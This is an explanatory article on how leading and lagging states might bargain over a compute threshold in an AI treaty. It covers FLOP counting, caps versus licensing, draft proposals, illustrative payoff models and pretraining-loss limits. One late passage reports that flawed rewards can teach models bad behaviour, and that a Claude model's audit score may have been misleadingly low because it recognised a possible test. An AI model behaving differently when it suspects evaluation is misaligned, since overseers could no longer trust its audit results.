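# Bargaining between leading and lagging states over an AI treaty threshold

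## What is a treaty threshold on AI training, and who would bargain over it?

A treaty threshold on AI training is an amount of computation, set in an international agreement, above which developers need permission to train a model or may not train it at all. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed such thresholds since 2023, mostly because they fear that the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, could help people build weapons or could escape human control.

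As of December 2026, no such treaty exists, and there is no public sign of any government negotiating over a particular number, in the 2026 US–China talks or anywhere else. The existing numbers come from domestic laws and drafts by private authors, so any account of what states would want is an inference from their likely interests.

### Counting training compute

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, through an enormous amount of arithmetic. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. One Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

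For a whole training run the sum is:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second × utilisation × time in seconds

A chip's utilisation is the share of its rated speed that it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at 990 trillion operations per second, ran at 50% utilisation for two million seconds (about 23 days), they would perform 1,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 × (2 × 10^6), or roughly 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time.

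The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that a training run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^27 would cost about a billion. A small change in the exponent therefore greatly changes who can afford to reach the threshold.

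Negotiators would also have to agree on what to count, because two governments could both accept a limit of 10^26 operations and have quite different training runs in mind. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data, while a recital of the EU's AI Act adds later stages such as fine-tuning. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets a separate, lower limit for post-training and prohibits shrinking the count by switching to a different number format. An appendix to the physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* has the broadest definition of these, counting data preparation and every other computation in a model's history.

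MIRI argues for limiting computation, even though the worry is about what models can do, because developers can estimate compute before they start training a model but learn its abilities only after training it, which may be too late. Outsiders can also check compute, at least in principle. The United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) includes the size and speed of training compute among the things one party might need to verify about another.

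Compute is only a loose measure of capability, and as algorithms become more efficient, developers get more capability from the same number of operations. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to about a third each year, and thinks it has been falling faster recently.

Some developers are already discussing an alternative to FLOP. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. These limits would be voluntary commitments by companies, and the draft treaties still use FLOP.

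### Licensing triggers and caps

A threshold can do two quite different jobs. A licensing trigger allows training above the line only with approval. A cap forbids it.

Suppose a state's largest planned run is 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25. A licensing trigger would require the developer to file documents, submit to tests and wait for approval, while a cap would force it to cancel the run or cut it to a third of its size. A government that would accept 10^25 as a trigger might well reject it as a cap, so it is hard to judge how demanding a proposal is from the number alone.

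Heim and Koessler argue for the milder use, with compute as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer examination. They regard it as a crude proxy for risk that should not determine on its own what developers must do. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) also proposes a trigger, though a strong one. Above its threshold, auditors would examine the model and its developer's security and governance, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause the work.

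In practice the two can overlap, as the annotated draft treaty shows. It requires states to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new international agency before the run begins, and to provide the training code and supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. But the agency can extend its review repeatedly, subject to appeal, and can order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour. A state that distrusts the reviewers could fear that it will never receive a licence.

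The same draft bans training runs above 10^24, but a 15-member council can allow larger ones by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medical technology or safety evaluations. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the same cap, but its council begins with only the United States and China, and may expand. A middle-sized country therefore has a far better chance of influencing exceptions under the 15-member council.

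### The numbers in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an international AI agreement. Four of them specify compute thresholds: the agreement by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

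| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Lower tier begins at | Duty in the lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (disputable) | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Reporting |

Koopmanschap and Barten class Aguirre's lower tier as licensing, but in the main text of his essay, developers must report their compute at 10^25, and licences depend on how capable a system is. The 10^25 cap listed for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain. Their paper mentions 10^25 as an example from regulatory proposals, an "initial ceiling" that brings closer scrutiny when crossed, which sounds more like a trigger than a cap. But the paper's purpose is to prevent training beyond some critical threshold,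 and Koopmanschap is an author of both works, so 10^25 may well be meant as a cap.

Even without that entry, the proposed caps differ by a factor of 1,000. Their proponents admit that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, but they respond to that uncertainty differently. MIRI, whose staff wrote the Scher agreement, concludes that the cap should be below existing frontier models. Its cap of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Aguirre set the 10^27 cap above every model trained up to that time, as a backstop against superintelligence, and left less extreme systems to liability law and safety regulation.

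Most earlier proposals set lower starting thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds for regulation at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and one proposal for a total ban above 2.5 × 10^25. Individual drafters have also raised their thresholds. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, with a threshold of 10^21, and in a companion paper reserved models above 10^24 for a single multinational institution. By 2025 Miotti's figures were 10^25 and 10^27. Frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would explain roughly a sevenfold rise over that interval, but the upper figure rose a thousandfold.

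Very low caps are harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most undisguised computing facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection gets much harder below that size. The 10,000 figure rests on one open-source study. By the calculation above, a cluster a tenth that size could complete a 10^24 run in just over three weeks. MIRI accepts this difficulty and proposes monitoring any group of more than 16 H100s. It notes that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24, which assumes they run at full speed; at 50% utilisation they would need four years.

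These drafts come from people who already favour international limits, so they are good evidence of what advocates consider workable but not of what any government would sign.

### Four groups of states

A state's distance from the AI frontier is likely to affect where it wants the threshold set. Four groups of states are enough for most of the analysis, though the boundaries between them are judgements.

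The United States is the leading state because its developers train the most capable models. How much compute those models take is less certain than it seemed. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people tend to overestimate it. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* had given an outside estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5.

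Both figures can be right, since "most" leaves room for a few much larger runs. But the gap affects how much a treaty would restrict American developers. A cap at 10^27 would allow ten times the compute they generally use if 10^26 is typical, but it would stop their largest runs if those already exceed 10^27.

China is the rival close enough to contest the United States' lead in AI. Scher and colleagues, who argue for a joint halt, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The gap looks different by other measures. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a figure that attributes to China 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or under 6%. American export controls affect that share, and also what China might ask for in return for accepting a limit.

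The fast followers are behind these two. They have funded national efforts to train large models but remain well short of the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest actor after China, which they don't name, is a couple of years behind. France, home of the developer Mistral AI, counts as a fast follower. So do South Korea, whose government funds a competition to build national models, and the United Arab Emirates, where a state-funded institute trains the Falcon series. Japan and India plausibly belong in this group too. These countries differ widely in money and chips, and some would resent being called followers.

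Most governments belong to the last group, states far behind, with no realistic prospect of training a frontier model in the next few years. Kenya, Bangladesh and Peru are examples. States in this group have no frontier training runs to give up, but they have an interest in who controls the models they will use, and they would hold a majority if each state had one vote.

Membership of these groups could change during the talks. MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication, but it estimates the gap between the United States and China at only six months, so the country that leads when talks begin might no longer lead when the agreement is signed.

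Falling compute requirements also blur the lower boundaries. If the requirement drops threefold a year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP when talks began would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later, within reach of states that could not have afforded it at the start. Followers can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities with much less compute by training on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, inferred from Anthropic's disclosure that if frontier models need so little compute, clusters outside any monitoring may soon be enough to build dangerous ones.

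Growth in hardware also brings more models above a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Most of these could still come from the United States and China, but a threshold that affects a handful of American and Chinese companies when diplomats first propose it could cover developers in Paris, Seoul and Abu Dhabi by the time it takes effect. A government that expects this has reason to bargain for terms that suit the position it hopes to hold by then, which may differ considerably from its current one.

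## What does each state gain or lose as the threshold moves?

A lower cap on training makes dangerous models less likely, which benefits every state. It also restricts a state's own developers, if they planned anything larger, and holds back the state's competitors. The net effect on a state depends mostly on how its own plans compare with the cap. The formula and numbers below illustrate this and do not estimate any real government's views.

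### A payoff for each state

Call the cap T and state i's largest planned training run P_i, both in FLOP. Compared with having no treaty, state i's payoff is:

payoff = s_i × S − c_i × r_i + g_i × r_j

- r_i is the cut that the cap forces on state i, counted in factors of ten. It equals log10(P_i / T) if the plan exceeds the cap, and zero otherwise.
- S is the cut in the largest run anywhere in the world, which stands for the safety that everyone gains from restraint.
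- r_j is the cut that falls on state i's main competitor. For the leading state that is the near rival, and for the other three it is the leading state.
- s_i, c_i and g_i are weights. They measure how much the state cares about safety, about its own cut (including any ground it loses) and about its competitor's cut.

The model assumes that everyone complies and that developers train right up to the cap. It counts in factors of ten, so a fall from 10^26 to 10^25 is treated as equal to one from 10^25 to 10^24, which is convenient but may be wrong. It also leaves out the benefits that states get from using each other's AI systems.

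### Four caps compared

Suppose the largest runs planned for next year are 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the leading state, 6 × 10^25 in the near rival, 2 × 10^25 in the fast follower and 3 × 10^23 in the state far behind. The table shows how much of its planned run each state could still carry out. The last column assumes that the state far behind quadruples its largest run every year.

| Cap (FLOP) | Leading state | Near rival | Fast follower | State far behind | Cap first binds the state far behind after |
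|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | All | All | All | All | 6 years |
| 10^26 | 1/3 | All | All | All | 5 years |
| 10^25 | 1/30 | 1/6 | 1/2 | All | 3 years |
| 10^24 | 1/300 | 1/60 | 1/20 | All | 1 year |

A small change in the cap can change which states it binds. For example, Scholefield and colleagues found one proposal with a ban above 2.5 × 10^25, which would bind the leading state and the near rival here but just miss the fast follower.

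The state far behind starts below every cap, with a largest run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but if that grows fourfold a year, it reaches 1.2 × 10^24 after one year and 1.9 × 10^25 after three. Frontier training compute has been growing at about the same rate, so this state could reach a cap without gaining any ground on the leader. It might also face restrictions from the start, since the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would require advance approval for a run of that initial size.

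We can turn these cuts into payoffs by giving every state the same weights: c = 1, s = 0.3 and g = 0.4. For each unit a state loses from a tenfold cut in its own run, it then gains 0.3 units from a tenfold cut in the world's largest run and 0.4 units from a tenfold cut in its competitor's run.

| Cap (FLOP) | Leading state | Near rival | Fast follower | State far behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
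| 10^26 | −0.33 | **0.33** | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10^25 | −0.72 | 0.26 | **0.73** | 1.03 |
| 10^24 | −1.02 | −0.04 | 0.43 | **1.73** |

For example, a 10^25 cap cuts the leading state's run by 1.48 factors of ten and the near rival's by 0.78. The near rival's payoff is therefore 0.3 × 1.48 − 1 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 1.48, or 0.26.

Each state ranks a different cap first (in bold). While the cap is above their own planned runs, the three states behind the leader each gain 0.7 from every tenfold reduction, because the leader's cut makes them both safer and more competitive. Once the cap falls below a state's own plan, that state also loses 1 for each further tenfold reduction, a net loss of 0.3. Each therefore does best when the cap equals its own planned run, which is 6 × 10^25 for the near rival, 2 × 10^25 for the fast follower and 3 × 10^23 for the state far behind. This gives each of them a motive to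 misstate its plans if other governments cannot see them.

The leading state has no such peak, because any cap that restricts another state also restricts it. It loses 0.7 for each tenfold reduction in the cap while it is the only state restricted, and 0.3 once the cap also restricts the near rival. It prefers any cap at or above 3 × 10^26, which for the coming year amounts to having no treaty.

Growth changes which cap the state far behind prefers. If the other three keep their plans fixed, its payoff from a 10^24 cap drops to 1.05 after two years, about the same as from a 10^25 cap. After three years it clearly prefers the 10^25 cap, which gives it 0.75, compared with 0.45 from the 10^24 cap.

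### When states fear catastrophe more

If every state's safety weight s rises from 0.3 to 0.8, all four prefer the 10^24 cap. With each tenfold cut in the cap, the states behind the leader now gain 1.2 from safety and competitive advantage combined and lose 1, so they keep gaining as the cap falls below their own plans.

The leading state's payoff now rises from −0.10 with a cap at 10^26 to 0.02 at 10^25 and 0.22 at 10^24. The mildest cap that binds anyone is its worst option because it restricts only the leader, while a stricter cap also restricts its rival. A negotiator who offers a worried leader a mild cap as a compromise could therefore be offering the option it likes least.

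These results depend on the assumption that each further tenfold cut in the cap causes the same loss. In reality, a very low cap would also block useful models, and at some point even a frightened government would stop wanting it lower.

### Licensing triggers

Under a licensing trigger, an approved run goes ahead in full, so the state only has to accept the delay and disclosure of a review. These may be much the same whether a run is three times or three hundred times the threshold.

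Suppose a state loses 0.2 when it has to undergo a review and gains 0.1 when its main competitor does. Each state whose largest run is reviewed also adds 0.05 to everyone's safety. These figures are as arbitrary as the earlier ones.

| Trigger (FLOP) | Leading state | Near rival | Fast follower | State far behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^26 | −0.15 | **0.15** | **0.15** | 0.15 |
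| 10^25 | **0.05** | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.25** |
| 10^24 | **0.05** | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.25** |

The leading state now prefers a low threshold. It faces review at 10^26 anyway, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds no further burden for it and brings its competitors under the same rules. The near rival prefers 10^26, which covers only the leading state. Of these four options, the fast follower also prefers 10^26. Its ideal threshold, though, would be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to just under 6 × 10^25, where both states ahead of it would need licences and it would not. The state far behind is indifferent between 10^25 and 10^24 for now, but a year of fourfold growth would make it prefer 10^25.

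All four states gain from a trigger at 10^25, but the leading state loses 0.72 under a cap at the same number. The states' agreement on the trigger is fragile because it depends on fair reviewers.

Suppose instead that the leader's rivals control the licensing body and might refuse the leader a licence while approving everyone else. At a 10^25 trigger, a refusal would force the leader to cut its run thirtyfold while the near rival went ahead with its own. In the model, the leader would lose about 1.27, after counting the small gain in safety, so a 4% chance of refusal is enough to cancel its gain of 0.05. At 10^24 a refusal would hurt more, and a chance of about 2% is enough. The leader would go back to wanting the highest threshold it could get. A near rival would have similar fears about a body run by the leader and its allies, and would hold out for 10^26, where it needs no licence.

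### How much do rivals' gains matter?

The weight g has a long history in the study of international relations. Realists, who emphasise that no higher authority protects states from one another, argue that governments compare their gains with those of others. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made this case against scholars who saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. He expressed a state's utility roughly as

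U = V − k × (W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, works through a case in which a state would gain 25 and its partner 60. With k = 0.7 the utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state just accepts. With k = 1 it would be −10, and the state would turn down a deal that benefits it.

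Grieco tested the idea on the Tokyo Round, the trade negotiations of 1973 to 1979. Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, a review of this literature, report that the agreements on government procurement and technical barriers failed even though the European Community stood to gain from them. The Europeans feared that the United States and Japan would gain more in critical technologies. Such fears should be weaker among allies bargaining over trade than in security matters, so the case suggests that they could be strong between the United States and China. But it is only one negotiation, and Grieco was testing his own theory.

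According to Hasenclever and colleagues, Grieco expects states to be more sensitive when their power is shrinking, and less sensitive when the difference in power is so large that no deal could change it. So a leading state with a narrowing lead would have a large g, and a state far behind would have a g near zero. With g set to zero, the state far behind gets a payoff of 0.74 from a 10^24 cap instead of 1.73, but that cap is still its first choice.

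A leading state preoccupied with its rival (one with a large g) might accept a very strict cap and still reject a moderate one. A cap at or below 6 × 10^25 removes the leader's entire fivefold advantage in compute over the near rival, and Grieco would expect the leader to resist that loss. Lowering the cap further takes away no more of that advantage, and it continues to hold the rival back. If the leader's g rises from 0.4 to 1, its payoff is −0.33 at 10^26, −0.26 at 10^25 and 0.04 at 10^24.

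Others doubt that relative gains block cooperation so often. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that they do so when there are two competitors but matter much less when there are more. This may not make an AI treaty with a hundred members easier than a bilateral one, because Snidal allows for an exception where a few states are central, and two states have most of the relevant power on AI. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces the concern with relative gains to the constraints that states face, not to their preferences. For AI, this would mean that g depends on whether a rival could turn better models into military or economic pressure, and would fall if something prevented that. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected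 that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument.

Lieshout's objection, which matters more for AI, is that a state should compare a deal with what would happen without it. A state may resent an ally's larger share and still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction. Similarly, a government that expects an unrestrained race to end in disaster could accept a cap that favours its rival.

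### Is the dispute over which deal, or over whether to have one?

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that states often agree that a deal is worthwhile but fight over its terms. Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient if no one can do better without someone else doing worse, and they call the set of such outcomes the Pareto frontier. In Krasner's account, governments readily saw that they should coordinate on global communications but disagreed about which point on the frontier to choose.

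The standard illustration is a game called Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the theatre or dancing. As Hasenclever and colleagues explain, neither has a reason to cheat, because someone who secretly departs from the plan ends up alone. Power determines the outcome. A strong state can exclude others from the talks, commit itself first, or use threats and promises to change what others want. It can also walk away if it needs the deal less.

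An AI threshold fits this description only if every state prefers some binding number to no treaty. With the original weights, the leading state prefers no treaty, because every cap that binds anyone makes it worse off. The states would then be disputing whether to have a treaty at all, and the leader would join only if concessions elsewhere made up its loss. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, likewise expect that a state that starts from a stronger position may stay out unless it receives concessions.

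If the leader becomes much more worried, so that its s rises to 0.9 while the others' stays at 0.3, every state gains from any cap between about 1.4 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^25. The leader wants the bottom of that range and the near rival wants the top, which is the kind of conflict Krasner described. Such a range exists once the leader's s passes about 0.72, so a change in one government's fears can shift the dispute from whether to have a treaty to where to set the cap.

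Even then, a cap differs from Krasner's cases because states are tempted to cheat. Two radio stations on the same frequency ruin each other's signal, whereas a secret training run still produces a model. If the near rival secretly carried out its full plan under a 10^25 cap, it would recover 0.78 and lose only 0.23 in safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a formal study of AI restraint, treats participation and compliance as separate decisions for this reason, although its values for each country are also illustrative.

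*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. The result depends on the gap in capability, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Both states race when they are nearly level and fear losing the race more than catastrophe, and both pause when they fear catastrophe enough. Between these cases, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

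That last case reverses the example above, where the leader was the reluctant party. The results differ because the payoff model assumes compliance, so laggards gain from the leader's larger cut, while Roussel and colleagues let each state decide for itself. Their model also has no threshold to bargain over, since states can only pause or race. The authors, some of whom belong to an organisation that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, though they think it is growing.

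Public statements from autumn 2026 also suggest a dispute over whether to have a deal. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and for Washington to stop selling powerful chips to China. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). US House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Still, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's next meeting. Politicians have reason to sound unwilling before they bargain, so these statements are weak evidence of what either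 government would accept.

In Krasner's cases, states created international rules for the radio spectrum, where no country could prevent interference alone. They created none for remote sensing, where power was lopsided, governments disagreed on basic principles, and a country with satellites could photograph others without asking. Training a frontier model is more like remote sensing, since the leading state needs no one's permission. But the nature of the dispute might change if its government came to believe that an accident in another country could be disastrous at home, because it would then need other states' restraint, as countries sharing the radio spectrum do.

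A licensing trigger fits Krasner's description better than a cap does, at least while states trust the reviewers. In the example, all four states gain from a trigger at 10^25, though the near rival and the fast follower would prefer 10^26. Much of the bargaining might then be over who controls the licensing body. The radio spectrum is a precedent here too. The International Telecommunication Union, which allocates it, gave each member one vote. Hasenclever and colleagues note that this let developing countries press demands that technologically advanced states could not completely ignore.

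## Why would a state want the limit just above its own plans?

In the example above, each state behind the leader does best when the cap equals its own largest planned run. A real government would probably ask for a slightly higher cap, because nobody knows the exact size of a run a year in advance, and a cap just below that size might force a developer to abandon a project it has already paid for. The payoff formula leaves out this sudden loss, since it assumes that a cap slightly below the plan lowers a state's payoff only slightly.

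### What a slack limit offers

A cap at 10^26 doesn't affect the near rival's plans this year, but the leader has to cut its run to a third of the planned size. In later years the cap may also stop the fast follower from catching up. Meanwhile, the near rival's government can tell voters and other governments that it has accepted a limit on a dangerous technology.

The payoff formula has no term for that last benefit, so suppose each state gets credit worth 0.05 for signing any treaty. The value of a cap at 10^27, which restricts nobody, then rises from zero to 0.05 for each of the four states. It is the only one of the four caps that the leading state prefers to having no treaty. A limit above every state's plans is therefore the easiest to agree on, even though it changes nothing at first.

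A leader might also want a cap just above its own plans, to hold back its rival later, if it expects better algorithms to replace larger runs. If the leader's largest run stays at 3 × 10^26, a cap of 10^27 never binds it, but stops a rival that is trying to make up for weaker methods with more chips. If both keep expanding their runs, however, the leader is likely to reach the cap first. With runs growing fourfold a year, the leader's 3 × 10^26 reaches 10^27 after about ten months and the near rival's 6 × 10^25 after two years. The rival would have to expand its runs about 25-fold a year to get there first.

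### Exaggerated plans

A state can also create headroom by overstating its plans. Suppose a treaty requires every state to halve its declared largest run. If the near rival plans a run of 6 × 10^25 but declares 1.2 × 10^26, it can comply and still train the model it meant to train. On paper, it has made the same cut as a leader that really halved its run. If negotiators instead set a single cap just above the largest declared plan, the leader has the stronger motive to exaggerate.

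A state that exaggerates its plans too much may frighten rivals into expanding theirs, and it will not be believed if it has too few chips for the run it declares. But satellite images of a data centre do not show what its owner has scheduled for next spring. A state may even be able to mislead rivals by saying nothing, since outsiders overestimated the compute behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models without Anthropic making any false claim.

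Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy too. When Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he acknowledged that the record gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. A refusal to disclose plans is therefore poor evidence that someone is exaggerating them.

### Compliance with undemanding treaties

Political scientists noticed decades ago that states keep most of their treaty commitments, even though punishment for breaking them is rare. Some researchers, including the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, inferred that enforcement matters little and that violations mostly come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) suggested that states may instead comply because the treaties require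 little beyond what they would have done anyway.

A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from their plans. A deeper treaty usually offers a larger reward for cheating, so a larger punishment must be threatened for it to hold. Governments that cannot arrange such punishment tend to sign shallow treaties instead. The historical record then shows high compliance and little enforcement, but we cannot tell from it whether a deep treaty would survive without enforcement.

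In the payoff formula, r_i measures the treaty's depth for each state, meaning how much the state must change its plans to comply. With a cap at 10^27, r_i is zero for all four states, so inspectors would find perfect compliance even though the treaty had changed nothing. If the cap were 10^26, three of the four would still comply without changing their plans, and only the leader's behaviour would show whether the treaty was having an effect.

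Compliance is therefore weak evidence of restraint, though a treaty with high compliance may still achieve something. Measuring a treaty's depth, or how much it changes what states do, requires estimating what each state would have done without it. This is as hard for naval ceilings and the SALT agreements on missiles as it would be for AI. It is harder still when states exaggerate their plans, because a shallow treaty then looks deep.

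### When a slack limit starts to bind

The main reply to Downs and his co-authors is that a limit can be slack today and bind tomorrow. How soon depends on the headroom and on the growth of planned compute. Let P be a state's largest run today, k × P the limit, and g the factor by which its planned runs grow each year. The limit first binds after t years, when

P × g^t = k × P, so t = ln(k) / ln(g)

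If the limit is ten times the current plan and annual growth is fivefold, t = ln(10) / ln(5), or about 1.4 years. The table gives t in years for other values.

| Limit as a multiple of current plan | Plans grow 1.5-fold a year | Plans double each year | Plans grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 2.9 |

When growth is fast, states soon reach even a generous limit. If growth is fivefold a year, raising the limit tenfold delays the date it binds by only 1.4 years, and a treaty that took that long to negotiate and ratify could bind on the day it took effect. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, the same increase delays that date by nearly six years.

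The formula assumes that the limit stays fixed and no state withdraws. Governments that signed because the limit was painless may ask for a higher one as their plans approach it, or withdraw. If the parties can't agree on a new limit, a cap that stays in force until they change it will eventually constrain their plans, whereas one that expires unless they renew it may never do so. In either case, perfect compliance in the first 1.4 years would be almost no evidence of whether states would comply in the following year, so Downs et al.'s point still holds for that initial period.

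### How the choice of unit can spare a state's plans

A state can get the same advantage by choosing what the treaty measures. The recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic over pretraining loss illustrates this. Because it concerns company commitments, it shows how the incentive could work among states but is not evidence of what any government wants.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is

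loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

where the sum runs over the N tokens of a test text and p(token) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss, so a limit on loss is a floor. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to train a model that scores below it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

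He did not name a limit, but he expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). OpenAI's best released model had a loss of 0.761 and its best internal model 0.732, according to 机器之心. A limit of 0.70 would let OpenAI lower its best internal loss by another 0.032.

That headroom would not last long at the current pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The headroom would last about a year and five months at the earlier rate, but only about two and a half months at the recent one. So a loss limit just beyond OpenAI's current models could come to restrict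 the company, although it would not do so on the day it was announced.

In his reply, Kaplan praised loss as a research tool. He first objected to using it for limits because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves through trial and feedback. The table uses figures from the reply, as reported by 机器之心, for four older OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests, and the two limits are invented for illustration.

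| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Forbidden by a loss limit of 0.89? | Forbidden by a capability limit of 140? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | No | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes | No |

The loss limit blocks GPT-4.5 but allows the stronger o3, while the capability limit blocks o3 but allows GPT-4.5. A state whose developers are good at reinforcement learning would therefore benefit from a loss limit. A state with plenty of chips for pretraining but weaker later training would prefer a capability limit. Either state could present its choice as a technical matter.

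Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing the last phase of pretraining. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost developers almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite loss on ordinary text because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur there. They think auditors who read the training code and data would catch anything so blatant, though subtler cases might be arguable. Between rival states, such audits would mean letting foreign inspectors read the code, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

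The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because flaws in the reward can teach a model bad behaviour. He cited audit scores for misaligned behaviour in four Claude models, which fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). He called this evidence preliminary, and the largest model was also the most likely to identify the audit as a possible test, which may have made its score misleadingly low.

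The way a model splits text into tokens can move a company closer to the limit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a naive per-token limit first. OpenAI employees answered that this was easy to correct and that they had not made a specific proposal.

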